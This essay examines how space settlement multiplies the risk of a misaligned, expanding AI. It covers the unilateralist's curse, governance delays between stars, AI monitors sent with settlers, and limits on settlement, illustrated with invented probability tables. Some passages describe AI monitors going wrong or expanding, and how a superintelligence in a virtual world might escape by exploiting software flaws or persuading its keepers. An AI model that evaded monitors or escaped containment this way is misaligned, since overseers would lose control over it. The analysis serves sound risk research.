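In a pure weakest-link problem, a settlement would achieve nothing by being more careful than the least careful settlement. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes that each member has a veto over the total, so one family that neglects its stretch of a shared sea wall can undo everybody else's work.

People often free ride on a public good, leaving the work to others they expect to provide it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding in weakest-link problems, where the smallest contribution sets the outcome for everyone, and the most in best-shot problems, where the largest does. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. A shared flood wall is a weakest-link problem, because a family that skimps on its stretch floods its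 own house. Finding a vaccine is a best-shot problem, because a laboratory can wait for a rival to find it. Like the family, a settlement has a selfish reason to take care, since it would probably be the first victim of any misaligned AI it built.

The danger to itself may not be enough to stop a settlement from building such an AI. A settlement with a hundredth of humanity's people would suffer only a hundredth of the loss. Its leaders might accept a 1% risk in return for independence from Earth and ignore the danger to everyone else.

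Settlements might also not know how careful the others were. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyse a weakest-link problem in which each member knows only its own costs. They find several equilibria, or patterns of behaviour that no member gains by abandoning alone, and even the best of these is inefficient. Settlements could end up in a bad equilibrium, in which each correctly expects its neighbours to be careless and skips expensive precautions because it would gain little from them.

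Aid donors have to find out which settlement is careless, and a settlement that wants to win a race will hide its AI work. If aid goes only to dangerous settlements, they have a reason to stay dangerous. Some of the aid might also make their AI more capable, since people who understand an AI well enough to make it safe can often make it more powerful.

### The most optimistic settlement decides

In 1859 the Australian grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

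*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when many people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, the person who most overestimates its benefits decides whether it happens. Harmful actions therefore happen too often, even if everybody means well.

In the model, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose several settlements are each deciding whether to switch on the same new AI, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error. Each settlement would then have about a 16% chance of approving it by mistake, and the chance that at least one of N settlements does so would be about 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N.

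| Settlements judging independently | Chance that at least one switches it on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | about 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the people involved share their evidence before anyone acts, but they accept that this can be slow, that the evidence may be dangerous to share, and that people often still disagree afterwards. They also show that sufficiently rational agents can correct for the unilateralist's curse without communicating, which would be useful to settlements whose radio messages take years to arrive. Each agent considers what is probably true if it alone favours acting. Being alone would be evidence against acting, so the agent requires stronger evidence before it goes ahead.

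In one version of the model, each of four agents should act only if it estimates the value of acting to be at least one standard deviation above zero. If the four settlements in the table followed this rule, the chance that at least one switched on the harmful AI would fall from about 50% to about 9%. The chance that at least one switched on an AI as beneficial as that one is harmful would fall only from almost 100% to 94%.

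*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't afflict every agent who acts alone. But settlements can correct for the curse only if they know roughly how many others face the same choice and trust them to be as cautious. A single settlement that didn't correct for it could still switch the AI on.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, which criticizes the idea of the curse, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support holding back. That is a good reason to doubt that holding back is the right rule for ordinary decisions, but a weaker reason here, because humanity survived every mistake in the historical record.

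### Agreement at a distance

Settlers could make and enforce agreements much more easily within the solar system than between stars. The table shows how long messages from Earth would take to arrive, and how long inspectors would take to arrive after somebody broke an agreement. For the stars, the last column assumes that inspectors leave as soon as the news reaches Earth and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any present spacecraft.

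| Place | One-way message | Question and answer | From the breach to the inspectors' arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | months, or years if the planets are badly placed |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | over 8 years | about 46 years |
| The star Gliese 581 | about 20 years | about 41 years | about 224 years |
| Far side of the galaxy | up to about 100,000 years | up to about 200,000 years | up to about 1.1 million years |

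Governments on Earth and Mars could negotiate by exchanging written messages, as governments did before the telegraph. Inspectors living permanently on Mars could report to Earth within an hour. But a signal from even the nearest star takes more than four years to reach Earth, so somebody there could start and finish building a superintelligence before anyone on Earth knew the work had begun.

Phil Torres, who writes about existential risk, thinks such distances rule out any common government. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres starts from Thomas Hobbes's argument that people need a state with a monopoly on force to protect them from each other. Torres expects settlers to evolve or redesign themselves into different species, with cultures so different that they can no longer understand each other's intentions. Each would arm itself for safety and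 its neighbours would see the weapons as a threat, a security dilemma that can lead to war even if everybody wants peace.

A government could not act in time to break this cycle. Torres compares such a government to police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. Threats of retaliation would not work either, according to Nautilus, because there could be billions of species and the victim might not know which one had attacked it.

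*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post that sets out Torres's argument, objects that isolation should make war less likely. On this view, colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and little reason to care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. This is a good objection for most causes of war, but colonies would have reason to care about distant neighbours who might build an AI that expands in every direction.

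The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accuses Torres of treating all distances alike. He considers communication delays of minutes or hours trivial, and compares delays of years or decades to those that ancient empires coped with, especially if people come to live much longer. He argues that only delays of millennia or more would have the effects Torres describes. The comparison with empires understates the problem, since news crossed the Roman Empire in weeks or months. But he is probably right about delays within the solar system, where the first settlements will be.

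Ćirković also thinks wars between stars would be rare because defenders would have an overwhelming advantage and attackers would have little to gain. Desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take, and billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. He makes an exception for a huge technological imbalance, which he considers highly unlikely between human factions. A settlement with a superintelligence would have that kind of technological lead over a settlement without one.

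Both authors worry mainly about war, which a government might prevent by making peace worth keeping. AI accidents are harder to prevent, because a friendly settlement could cause one while keeping all its promises.

### Fear of a first strike

The essayist Forrest Landry thinks that even people on Earth and Mars would be too far apart to trust each other. He expects the limits on communication to make their cultures diverge, and then their technologies, until neither side could keep track of the weapons the other might have. Each would know only that the other could destroy it without warning, so he concludes that one of them would "for sure" strike first.

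A critic replied that for a long time messages between Britain and Australia took months, yet Australians showed no desire to attack Britain. The critic added that people on Earth and Mars could watch the same news, study at each other's universities and send weapons inspectors. Landry, who was thinking of hundreds or thousands of years, answered that modern technology makes cultures change much faster than they did under the old empires, and that even societies whose members all watch the news have become more divided.

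Other readers disputed individual steps in the argument, suggesting that one planet might have good enough technology to watch the other, or that both might have reached the limits of technology before Mars could support itself. Another reader pointed out that there might be settlements on the Moon, around Jupiter and elsewhere, and that an attacker would have to fear their retaliation. This threat would help only if those settlements could tell who had attacked, which is easier with five suspects than with Torres's billions.

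Landry shows that a first strike is possible, but his critics are right that he does not show it is inevitable. AI would make one more tempting. If a government on Mars believed that Earth was a month away from building a superintelligence, it might think it had a month left to attack. Inspectors living on both planets would reduce that fear if each government let them into its data centres and believed their reports.

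### A common constitution

In his comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Ord proposes a common constitution that would ban attacks, preparing advanced weapons for them, and seizing new territory in inappropriate ways. It would still leave the risk of accidents.

The settlements could add a rule about accidents, such as one that forbids switching on a new superintelligence until the others have examined it. They would then have to decide how many of the others must agree. If every settlement had to agree, any one of them could block an AI that would have helped everybody. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. If a majority were enough, the minority would have to accept a risk to their lives that they had voted against. A vote among settlements around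 different stars would also take decades.

Someone would also have to enforce the rule. If defence is easier than attack, a settlement that broke the rule could keep its neighbours from intervening. If attack is easier, the neighbours could force it to obey, but they could also conquer it for worse reasons. Aviel Parrack worries about the first case, in which every civilisation could defend itself but none could stop another from torturing its own people.

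The constitution would also weaken over time. A settlement's founders could sign it before they left Earth, but their great-grandchildren would not have agreed to it themselves.

### Monitors that travel with settlers

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that settlers would doom the long-term future. He thinks people would probably find a way to enforce laws, for example by sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them breaking those laws. Finnveden cites the idea with approval. Because the monitors would be with the settlers, they could act immediately, however far away Earth was.

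Both men mention the proposal only briefly. Stone gives a fuller account of what such a system would need in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. He sets six requirements:

1. The system spreads ahead of the settlers, or at least with them.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galactic catastrophe or to suffering on an astronomical scale.
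4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has enough power to stop anyone from causing either.
6. It can detect new alien civilisations and either join itself to them or work with them.

Stone says the third, fourth and fifth requirements basically describe God. He thinks meeting them would probably take a superintelligence, or many superintelligences that act separately but coordinate to work around the delays.

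The third is especially hard to meet, because Stone suspects that his list covers less than half of the ways to destroy a galactic civilisation. Preventing only dangerous AI would be easier, as long as building a superintelligence still took more chips and electricity than anyone could hide.

Any monitor that can stop a superintelligence has to be roughly as capable as one. So even a small farming settlement that would never have built a superintelligence would get one to monitor it. If that monitor were misaligned and expansionist, it would itself be the disaster it was meant to prevent.

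The monitors would therefore have to meet the same standard as the settlements. To keep the total risk across a thousand settlements to 1%, that standard is about one failure in 100,000. Suppose each settlement has a 1% chance of building a dangerous AI, and its monitor stops 99.9% of such AIs. The risk from each settlement's AI is then one in 100,000, which just meets the standard. But if each monitor also has a separate one in 10,000 chance of going wrong and expanding, the total risk for a thousand settlements is about 10%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the monitors. The monitors are still worth having on these invented numbers, since the total risk without them is over 99.99%.

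If every settlement used the same monitor, there would be fewer separate chances of disaster, but all the copies would share any blind spot. If there were a 5% chance that the monitor could not detect some common kind of dangerous AI, the total risk could not be much below 5%, however well the copies did everything else.

### Monitoring that looks for one thing

Jacob Watts, commenting on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, thinks making something like a god would be a bad way to handle the problem. He proposes a network of machines that look only for anyone building weapons that could end civilisation, and instantly delete all other data. The network would have little power of its own. It would raise the alarm, and people would decide what to do under fair local rules.

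He would also vary the level of oversight. In a world of poor farmers, nobody would need to know what people wrote in their diaries, but the head of automated research at a firm whose products could become weapons might need much more oversight.

Stone liked the idea but asked whether help could arrive in time. For example, somebody might trigger vacuum decay (also called vacuum collapse) before anyone responded to an alarm, so he thought the scheme would need almost instant communication between stars.

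Watts's scheme is better suited to AI. A large AI project takes months and needs visible equipment, so the local police would have time to close it down. But if the local government was running the project, its police would do nothing, and the nearest outside help might be 46 years away. To deal with uncooperative governments, Watts would have other settlements bomb or invade any place that could not prove it had such a system. He concedes that the monitors might have to be powerful and local after all, which would make privacy hard to preserve, but he hopes engineers could make them incapable of doing anything other than their intended task.

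Another suggestion is that settlements could cooperate without communicating, through acausal trade. Each side would predict what the other would agree to and then keep its own part of the bargain. Sharmake hopes that very accurate simulations could make this a substitute for government across the galaxy. Stone isn't sure that anyone could rely on it, and he can't imagine humans managing it if they spread out before they had superintelligence. It seems least likely to work with careless settlements, which might not bother to make the predictions.

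### The same values everywhere

Settlements would need much less policing if they all wanted the same things. They might, if Stone is right that advanced civilisations could converge on the same moral truths.

Nobody knows whether that would happen, and Ćirković gives a reason to think competition might favour the wrong values. He argues that a machine devoted to making paperclips would lose any realistic conflict with one devoted to making spaceships, so the universe is more likely to fill with spaceships. He means this as reassurance that absurd goals will die out, but the winner in his example is still an expansionist AI, and which object it makes would matter little to the people in its path.

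Sending the same AI to every settlement would not depend on moral truths or on competition, but it would be difficult to keep the copies the same. Even if the updates that Stone suggests travelled at the speed of light, a settlement 1,000 light years from the centre would always be at least a thousand years behind, and two settlements on opposite sides of the centre could be running versions written centuries apart. If one version contained a mistake, each settlement would receive the mistake before the correction.

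OscarD accepts that security may require some regularity and conformity. How much it requires depends on what the AIs have to agree about. A rule against building unapproved superintelligences would require less conformity than a shared view of how to live, because people could still disagree about almost everything else.

### Tyranny and locked-in mistakes

Stone admits that his governing system has "very authoritarian vibes". He hopes that a long period of reflection before anyone leaves for the stars would let people work out how to protect freedom, or find another solution.

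Bostrom has made a similar proposal for Earth, which Nielsen (2023) discusses in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom's idea is that people may someday invent a technology so dangerous that it will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments change. He thinks states would then have to watch everyone closely enough to stop any small group preparing mass destruction, and some global authority would have to make the states cooperate. Nielsen sums up the obvious objection as "the bad news is you now live under Big Brother".

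Despite his reservations about surveillance, Nielsen asks whether people could design a form of it with very strong guarantees that it would stop catastrophes and leave everyone at least as free as they are today. Technology companies already know far more about their users than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, and he is surprised by how little harm they seem to have done. He also notes that governments have usually set up surveillance with little outside oversight, so there may be easy improvements that nobody has tried. But he offers no design, and technology companies are a poor model for a monitor that nobody can escape, because their customers can leave.

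Ćirković is much more hostile to Torres's argument. He says that, if sound, it would justify repressive control on Earth too, because people here will also become more diverse. He finds that conclusion repugnant, and blames history's worst crimes on attempts to impose uniformity, not on diversity. In a footnote to *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he adds that the same objection may apply to a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single authority in control of everything important. That history is a strong argument against giving anyone such power, but it leaves open how to stop a careless settlement, and a misaligned AI that took over everything would leave no diversity.

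A tyrannical monitor would be worse than a tyrannical government because its rule might never end. Human tyrants die, and their soldiers sometimes change sides, but no one could overthrow a monitor that meets Stone's second requirement. Even a monitor built with good intentions could preserve its designers' mistakes. If people in 1800 had built a perfect enforcer of their moral views, some countries would still have slavery.

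Stone considers giving the system a back door that would let somebody start a galactic catastrophe if the system had failed to prevent astronomical suffering, because he thinks such suffering might sometimes be even worse than the catastrophe. But anyone who found the back door could use it, so it would bring back the danger the system was supposed to remove.

### Enforcers with limited power

Parrack long opposed strong government in space for fear of tyranny, but has started to think people might be able to make it safe. In a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Parrack points out that governments on Earth already weaken the link between power and ruthlessness with elections, courts and other checks, and proposes taking this much further. AIs called "servant angels" would have enough force to prevent catastrophes but hardly any freedom to decide how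 to use it. People would otherwise keep almost every freedom, especially in virtual worlds where their experiments could not harm anyone outside.

The angels would enforce only a few rules, such as a limit on suffering, and people could amend the rules as their cultures changed. Parrack prefers this to building a good god and hoping for the best, because people could introduce the system gradually, giving it more power only as they got better assurances about it.

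Parrack admits to "hand waving a lot". The plan requires a science of intelligence good enough to verify that the angels are trustworthy, which means solving most of the alignment problem first. Stone replies that everything depends on what people mean by goodness when they design the angels. The power to amend the rules is also a weak point, because a future majority could use the angels to oppress everyone else if amendments are easy, and the founders' mistakes will last if amendments are hard.

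Even so, limiting what each enforcer can do alone might help a great deal. The next table extends the earlier example of a thousand settlements, each with a 1% chance of building a dangerous AI. Each monitor misses one in a thousand such AIs and has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong and expanding. All these chances are invented and are assumed to be independent.

| Monitors in each settlement | Chance that a dangerous AI gets past them | Chance that the monitors cause the disaster | Total risk for 1,000 settlements |
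|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | none | over 99.99% |
| One | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Two, and either can act alone | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 10,000 | 18% |
| Two, and both must agree to act | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 2% |

Adding a second monitor that can act alone increases the risk, because either monitor could then misuse force on its own. If each needs the other's consent to use force, the total risk falls to about 2%, compared with about 10% for a single monitor. That is still twice the target of 1%.

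Engineers would have to build the second monitor so that the first could not easily disable it or persuade it to go along. The two monitors would also need designs that do not share faults. If both were copies of one AI, they might fail together, and the second would give almost no protection against the first.

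## Whether limits on settlement could prevent it

Laws and monitors would let people settle wherever they liked but stop them from building dangerous AI. Governments could instead limit settlement itself, so that fewer places could ever start a spreading catastrophe. In his 2026 sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone argues that a galactic catastrophe becomes inevitable when the actors in space, whether civilisations or single superintelligences, have three features:

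- They are powerful enough to start one, deliberately or by accident.
- They are divergent, so they act independently and may come to value different things.
- They are abundant and live in many different places.

Removing any one of the three would reduce the danger. Stone judges each plan by how feasible it is and how much it gives up. He wants people to use as much of the reachable universe as possible for something good, have lives worth living, and stay free to choose their own goals. He doesn't favour any of the plans, and expects any plan made now to be very bad.

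He thinks divergence is probably the easiest feature to remove, for instance by giving every settlement the same AI. He also considers letting civilisations diverge but moving them apart so fast that the expansion of the universe would eventually separate them for ever. No AI could then cross from one to another. However, the journey would use resources that people could otherwise use to live well. Limits on settlement mostly affect the other two features, power and abundance.

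### Waiting

The mildest limit is to delay settlement. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone wants a system of government ready before the first interstellar mission leaves, and says people may have to prevent missions until then.

Delaying settlement helps if settlements become safer with time. Suppose g, the chance per century that a given settlement starts a spreading catastrophe, is 1 in 1,000 for the next ten centuries and 1 in a million after that. If humanity had a thousand settlements from the start, its chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for those ten centuries would be about 0.005%. With only one settled place, the chance would be 99%, and people could then expand with a thousandth of the earlier risk per settlement. These numbers are invented, and they leave out local catastrophes, which are more dangerous when humanity has only one settled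 place.

Another critic, like Finnveden, told Stone that humanity would have superintelligence long before it had an interstellar civilisation. Stone replied that AI good enough to transform technology might come first, and that somebody might launch a ship before superintelligence arrived. He would rather avoid interstellar travel completely until people have solved the problems he describes, though he calls this a personal preference and not a strong opinion. If the time between the first possible launch and superintelligence is short, little would be lost by banning interstellar travel during it.

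Gottlieb also mentions practical reasons to wait, since later settlers may have better engines, cheaper launches and more wisdom. He adds that people who think humanity is living through an especially dangerous time have less reason to wait. That is a good argument for hurrying if the danger is nuclear war, but it is weak if the danger is a misaligned AI on Earth, because the AI might well follow the settlers.

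### When a limit comes too late

A faster ship could still overtake a first mission, as Stone accepts, and the time available to do so depends on the first ship's speed. The table assumes that both ships travel to the nearest star, the second at half the speed of light.

| Speed of the first ship | Length of its journey | Latest time for the second ship to leave and still arrive first |
|---|---|---|
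| 17 km a second, like Voyager 1 | about 75,000 years | about 75,000 years later |
| 1% of the speed of light | 420 years | about 410 years later |
| 10% of the speed of light | 42 years | about 34 years later |
| 50% of the speed of light | 8.4 years | it must leave at the same time |

A ban could allow slow ships and forbid fast ones, since a government could send a faster ship to overtake a slow one. But this would work only against a few ships. If somebody launched probes towards millions of stars at once, their government would need a pursuer for each probe.

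If a self-sustaining colony on Mars is the point of no return, as Stone recalls Deudney arguing, a limit on settling Mars would have to start much sooner. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022) quotes a similar point from Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, that once people live across the solar system, a world government on Earth "becomes one of many world governments". Deudney argues that humanity should give up colonising planets, mining asteroids and building very large structures in space, even if it learns how to do these things.

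AI is only one of his reasons. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, lists four main worries in the book:

- Weapons in space will make nuclear war on Earth more likely.
- Space expansion will push the world towards a single authoritarian state.
- Somebody will use the technology for deflecting asteroids to aim one at Earth.
- A Martian colony will eventually turn on Earth.

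Milligan agrees that expansion brings risks but finds no compelling case against it, since he sees no obvious less risky path. A critical review in The Space Review objects that there is hardly any evidence about how the geography of space would affect the politics of people living there. That is true, but the lack of evidence weakens confident optimism as much as Deudney's pessimism.

*A Brief Chat on World Government*, a short dialogue posted online, would also forbid attempts to colonise Mars, but only until Earth has a world government. It argues that if people left earlier, the speed of light would permanently split humanity into competing factions that nobody could control. Crawford's figures make this hard to believe within the solar system. A message takes only about five hours to reach even Pluto, whereas news might have taken weeks to travel from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787,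 when the American states drew up a federal constitution. Crawford would allow settlement only inside an existing federation that protected each colony's liberties from the start. His condition would also delay settlement considerably, because he expects a world government to take much of this century to develop.

Governments on Earth could enforce conditions on a Martian town while it depended on supplies from Earth. They would lose this power when the town became self-sufficient, which is also when it would become a real backup for humanity. They might partly avoid this problem by helping settlers make their own food, medicines and simple machines while keeping the manufacture of advanced computer chips on Earth. The town could then survive a catastrophe on Earth, but it could not build a superintelligence unless it had stockpiled chips or learned to make them.

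### Limits on number

With the arbitrary figures Ord uses in his risk model, the safest number of planets is six. Governments could try to stop settling new planets at whatever number turned out to be safest. Stone describes this number as large enough for humanity to survive local disasters and small enough for the settlements to coordinate or monitor each other. He expects people to keep revising it as they learn more about physics and how fast values drift.

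A cap on the number of settlements would be hard to keep even if nobody launched a ship to found a new one. N is the number of self-governing settlements, so it would rise if a province on Mars declared independence, and a cap would have to forbid secession too. Crawford takes the United States as evidence that a federation can expand peacefully, since it grew from 13 states to 50 with only one war between them. But that war began because southern states tried to leave, and the others kept them in by force. Forcing a breakaway settlement to stay might be much more dangerous if it could build a superintelligence.

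Governments could also limit how far people settled. Gottlieb discusses Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can rule only places its messages can reach in about three months and its army in about six. Gottlieb concludes that people could govern space out to about six light months from the centre. That seems too generous, because an army travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cover only about 18 light days in six months. Both distances are far beyond Pluto but far short of the nearest star, so on this estimate one government could rule many settlements around the Sun but none around other stars.

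### Limits on resources

Stone suggests capping what any settler may own, to make settlers less powerful. The cap would depend on the smallest amount of resources that could start a galactic catastrophe, whether that was one star system or a million. A single enforcer would be allowed more than anyone else so that it could stop people who broke the rule, and it could use its resources for good the rest of the time.

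Several settlements could evade the cap by pooling their resources. Stone would have the enforcer oversee their communications and draw borders around their resources, but he admits this is "in deep tension with free will". The enforcer might also become corrupt or cause a catastrophe itself. Without an enforcer, settlements could agree to act together against any that grew too large. Stone doubts this would last, because among billions of civilisations a few would often decide that the cap was stupid and combine their resources.

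The proposed cap of one star suits vacuum decay, which might take at least the energy of a star to trigger, much better than it suits AI. The Sun gives off enough power to run nearly 400 million billion one-gigawatt data centres, so a settlement could stay far below the cap and still build a superintelligence. A cap meant for AI would have to limit the number of chips, and it would have to fall as engineers learned to do more with fewer. If the number of chips needed to build a superintelligence halved every ten years (an invented rate), the cap would have to be about a thousand times lower after a century. By then it might forbid computers that hospitals and farms relied on.

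Even a loose cap on each settlement's resources could make a disaster less likely to spread. A misaligned AI that took over a settlement with few resources would have little to attack with, and its neighbours could probably hold out if defence is easier than attack.

### Settlements that cannot start a catastrophe

Ord's answer to Stone was that humanity could settle widely if almost none of the settlements were able to destroy the rest. He suggests three kinds that might qualify:

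- outposts without people, which could collect energy for later projects or produce "pure happiness";
- societies in which people live well with relatively simple technology;
- virtual worlds maintained by machines, whose inhabitants have no way to affect anything outside.

He also suggests finding, before anybody leaves, every danger that could spread, and building several layers of protection against each. That would allow any kind of settlement, but nobody could be sure the list of dangers was complete.

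Restrictions of this kind could greatly reduce the risk. If a thousand unrestricted settlements each had a g of one in a million, the total risk would be about 0.1% a century. If restricting 990 of them cut each one's g to a thousandth of that, the total would fall to about 0.0011%, most of it from the ten that remained unrestricted.

A government might also like outposts without people because it could not hope to rule colonists light years away. But machines that could run an outpost without help for thousands of years would have to be very capable, so each outpost would be another place where an AI could go wrong. An outpost without people also could not preserve humanity if everyone on Earth died.

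A society with simple technology could survive on a planet much like Earth, but it could not build ships to resettle other worlds after a disaster. Its technology might also not stay simple, since people on Earth went from the first steam engines to AI in about three centuries. To keep it simple, the founders would have to leave behind something strong enough to stop their descendants from inventing things. Many descendants would see it as a tyrant, particularly if their children were dying of diseases that other settlements could cure.

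Stone sees few practical obstacles to virtual worlds if digital minds can be conscious. He believes they can, though the philosopher David Pearce disagrees. Stone adds that digital minds would need less energy than people with bodies to have good experiences. Virtual worlds would still pose a safety risk, because clever people in one could build a superintelligence there. It would be harmless only if it couldn't find a flaw in the software containing it or persuade the machines outside to let it out.

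In all three cases, safety would depend on machines that the inhabitants could not control. The restricted settlements would be a thousand times safer, as in the example, only if those machines almost never failed. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes superintelligent surveillance on every probe to prevent "galactic anarchy", an idea close to Shlegeris's monitors.

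### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred countries have joined, gives governments some of the power they would need to limit settlement. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies and citizens do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise their activities. A company therefore needs a government's permission to found a settlement.

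But the treaty, which forbids countries to claim territory in space, does not limit how many settlements they may authorise, how far away these may be or what their inhabitants may build. A government that wanted a colony could approve one. Countries can also leave the treaty on a year's notice, and an amendment that added a cap on settlements would bind only those that accepted it. According to Milligan, people already doubt whether the treaty can stay relevant, given newer agreements on conduct in space and American and European laws that let companies mine asteroids.

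Crawford would start by strengthening the United Nations. The UN could set up a world space agency or put space under its Trusteeship Council, which used to oversee territories on their way to self-government and now has no work. Neither body could stop a powerful country unless its members gave it far more authority than they have given the UN so far.

Antarctica is one encouraging precedent, which Stone mentions for a slightly different purpose. People once expected countries to mine it, expand into it and use it for strategic control, but governments agreed to keep it for science and wildlife. But Antarctica was an easy case, because few people wanted to live there and nobody could leave it for somewhere beyond the reach of the law.

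### Who would want a ban

Hanson thinks governments might want to stop interstellar settlement for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines a strong world government a few centuries from now that manages economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values. Independent colonies could undo this. They might let their populations explode, or develop industries that outcompete those at home. They would also lower the status of the people in charge, who would therefore want either to ban colonies or to control them tightly.

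If Hanson is right, a ban might be easier to obtain than it now seems, but fear of AI could become an excuse for the ban. A government that wanted to keep its power would have little reason to announce that the danger had passed.

The engineer Kenneth Roy fears a world like North Korea, whose government he thinks only outsiders could remove. In a review of *Dark Skies* (Roy 2020), he suggests that colonies on Mars or in the asteroid belt might hold a tyrannical world government in check. Deudney's view is almost the opposite. As Crawford explains it, Deudney thinks that a world government with no outside enemies would have less reason to become repressive, and that colonies would become those enemies. Both effects seem possible. Colonies would be more useful if people were already living under a tyranny, and would do more harm if their government was still free but easily frightened.

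### One unlicensed launch

A ban on interstellar settlement would fail if one group escaped it and kept expanding. If the group began with one settlement and the number doubled every thousand years, it would have about a million after 20,000 years. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the cosmic commons*, argues that a selection effect may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. If most people stayed at home and a few kept moving, those few would settle the frontier, whatever the majority had agreed.

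The ban would therefore also fail if any one group broke it. If five governments could launch such a mission and each had a 1% chance per century of doing so illegally, the chance that at least one did would be about 5%. With a thousand groups, it would be over 99.99%. In *I Need Some Space, Man*, Alibi expects control to weaken as more groups gain access to space. Governments can control space activities fairly easily now, but they would find it much harder if ordinary people could buy spacecraft as they now buy ocean-going yachts.

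Fast ships would be hard to hide because they need so much energy. A thousand-tonne ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as the world now uses in about nine months. At 1% of the speed of light, it would have about as much as the world uses in three days, and at Voyager's speed, as much as a large power station produces in 40 hours. Governments could more easily miss a slower ship, but they could also more easily overtake it.

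A small probe would need far less energy than a crewed ship. One kilogram moving at a tenth of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in about five days, though launching it would take more. If a probe that small could carry an AI and build factories when it arrived, a ban on crewed ships alone would not be enough.

Governments could also enforce a ban more easily while everybody lived on Earth, where satellites can watch every launch site and a rocket needs to reach about 11 kilometres a second to escape. The escape speed is only 2.4 kilometres a second from the Moon and about half a kilometre a second from the asteroid Ceres. Each new settlement in the solar system would add a place from which somebody might leave for the stars, and it would probably be harder to watch than Earth.

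Roy gives a similar warning about bans on research. Even if Earth and most settlements gave up a dangerous technology, he says, one isolated settlement could still develop it. His example is the redesign of human beings, but the same would be true of superintelligence. He still opposes giving up settlement, because he expects somebody to develop these technologies on Earth anyway and thinks it might be safer to study them at remote stations that others could destroy if anything escaped. This might work for a dangerous microbe, but an AI could transmit itself by radio before anyone decided to destroy the station.

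### What a limit would cost

People who favour a large civilisation might accept some extra risk to get one. Their gain from each further settlement depends on whether the risk recurs every century or occurs only once.

Take the recurring risk first, with no local catastrophes. N settlements start a spreading catastrophe at a rate of about N × g per century, so on average they last 1 / (N × g) centuries. If each settlement is worth one unit of value for every century it lasts, the expected total is

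N × 1 / (N × g) = 1 / g

The number of settlements, N, cancels out because ten times as many settlements produce value ten times as fast but last a tenth as long. This explains Ord's worst case, in which settling other star systems gains nothing over staying at one.

Extra settlements add value as long as they still protect against local catastrophes. The next table uses Ord's figures, a 10% local risk per century and a g of one in a million. Its unit of value is the settlement-century, so ten settlements that last five centuries are worth 50.

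| Settlements | Average time until all are lost | Expected total value in settlement-centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 centuries | 10 |
| 3 | about 1,000 centuries | about 3,000 |
| 6 | about 143,000 centuries | about 860,000 |
| 7 | about 141,000 centuries | about 986,000 |
| 10 | about 100,000 centuries | almost 1 million |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 centuries | about 1 million |

Six settlements are the safest, and a seventh adds about 15% to the expected value because it adds very little risk. Settlements beyond the tenth add almost nothing. On these figures, humanity would lose almost nothing under a cap of ten, but it would lose almost everything under a complete ban on settlement, because the risk would be about 14,000 times higher with a single planet than with six.

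Restricting what settlements can do would raise the ceiling. In the earlier mixture of 990 restricted settlements and ten unrestricted ones, the average g falls to about a ninetieth of what it was, so the expected value rises from 1 million to about 91 million settlement-centuries.

The ceiling also depends on humanity having unlimited time. A civilisation with limited time has more reason to spread quickly. If people could use space for only a million years, one settlement with no local risk would produce about 10,000 settlement-centuries, a hundred about 630,000, and a thousand almost a million.

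### The cost when the risk comes once

If each settlement instead has a single AI transition, with the one-off risk q, all N get through with a chance of (1 − q)^N. The expected number of settlements that survive is therefore

N × (1 − q)^N

The table again uses an invented q of 1%.

| Settlements attempted | Chance that all get through | Expected number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 |
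| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 61% | 30 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 200 | 13% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04 |

The expected number is highest at about a hundred settlements, or 1/q, but aiming for that peak would mean accepting a 63% chance that everyone dies. A government that would accept no more than a 10% risk would stop at ten settlements, with about a quarter of the expected value at the peak. In the earlier example, with a 10% local risk per century, the safest number over ten centuries was three.

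The best number of settlements is also lower if value grows more slowly than the number of settlements. Many people would think the second inhabited world matters more than the thousandth. If value grew with the square root of the number of settlements, the best number would be about 50, with a 39% risk of losing everything.

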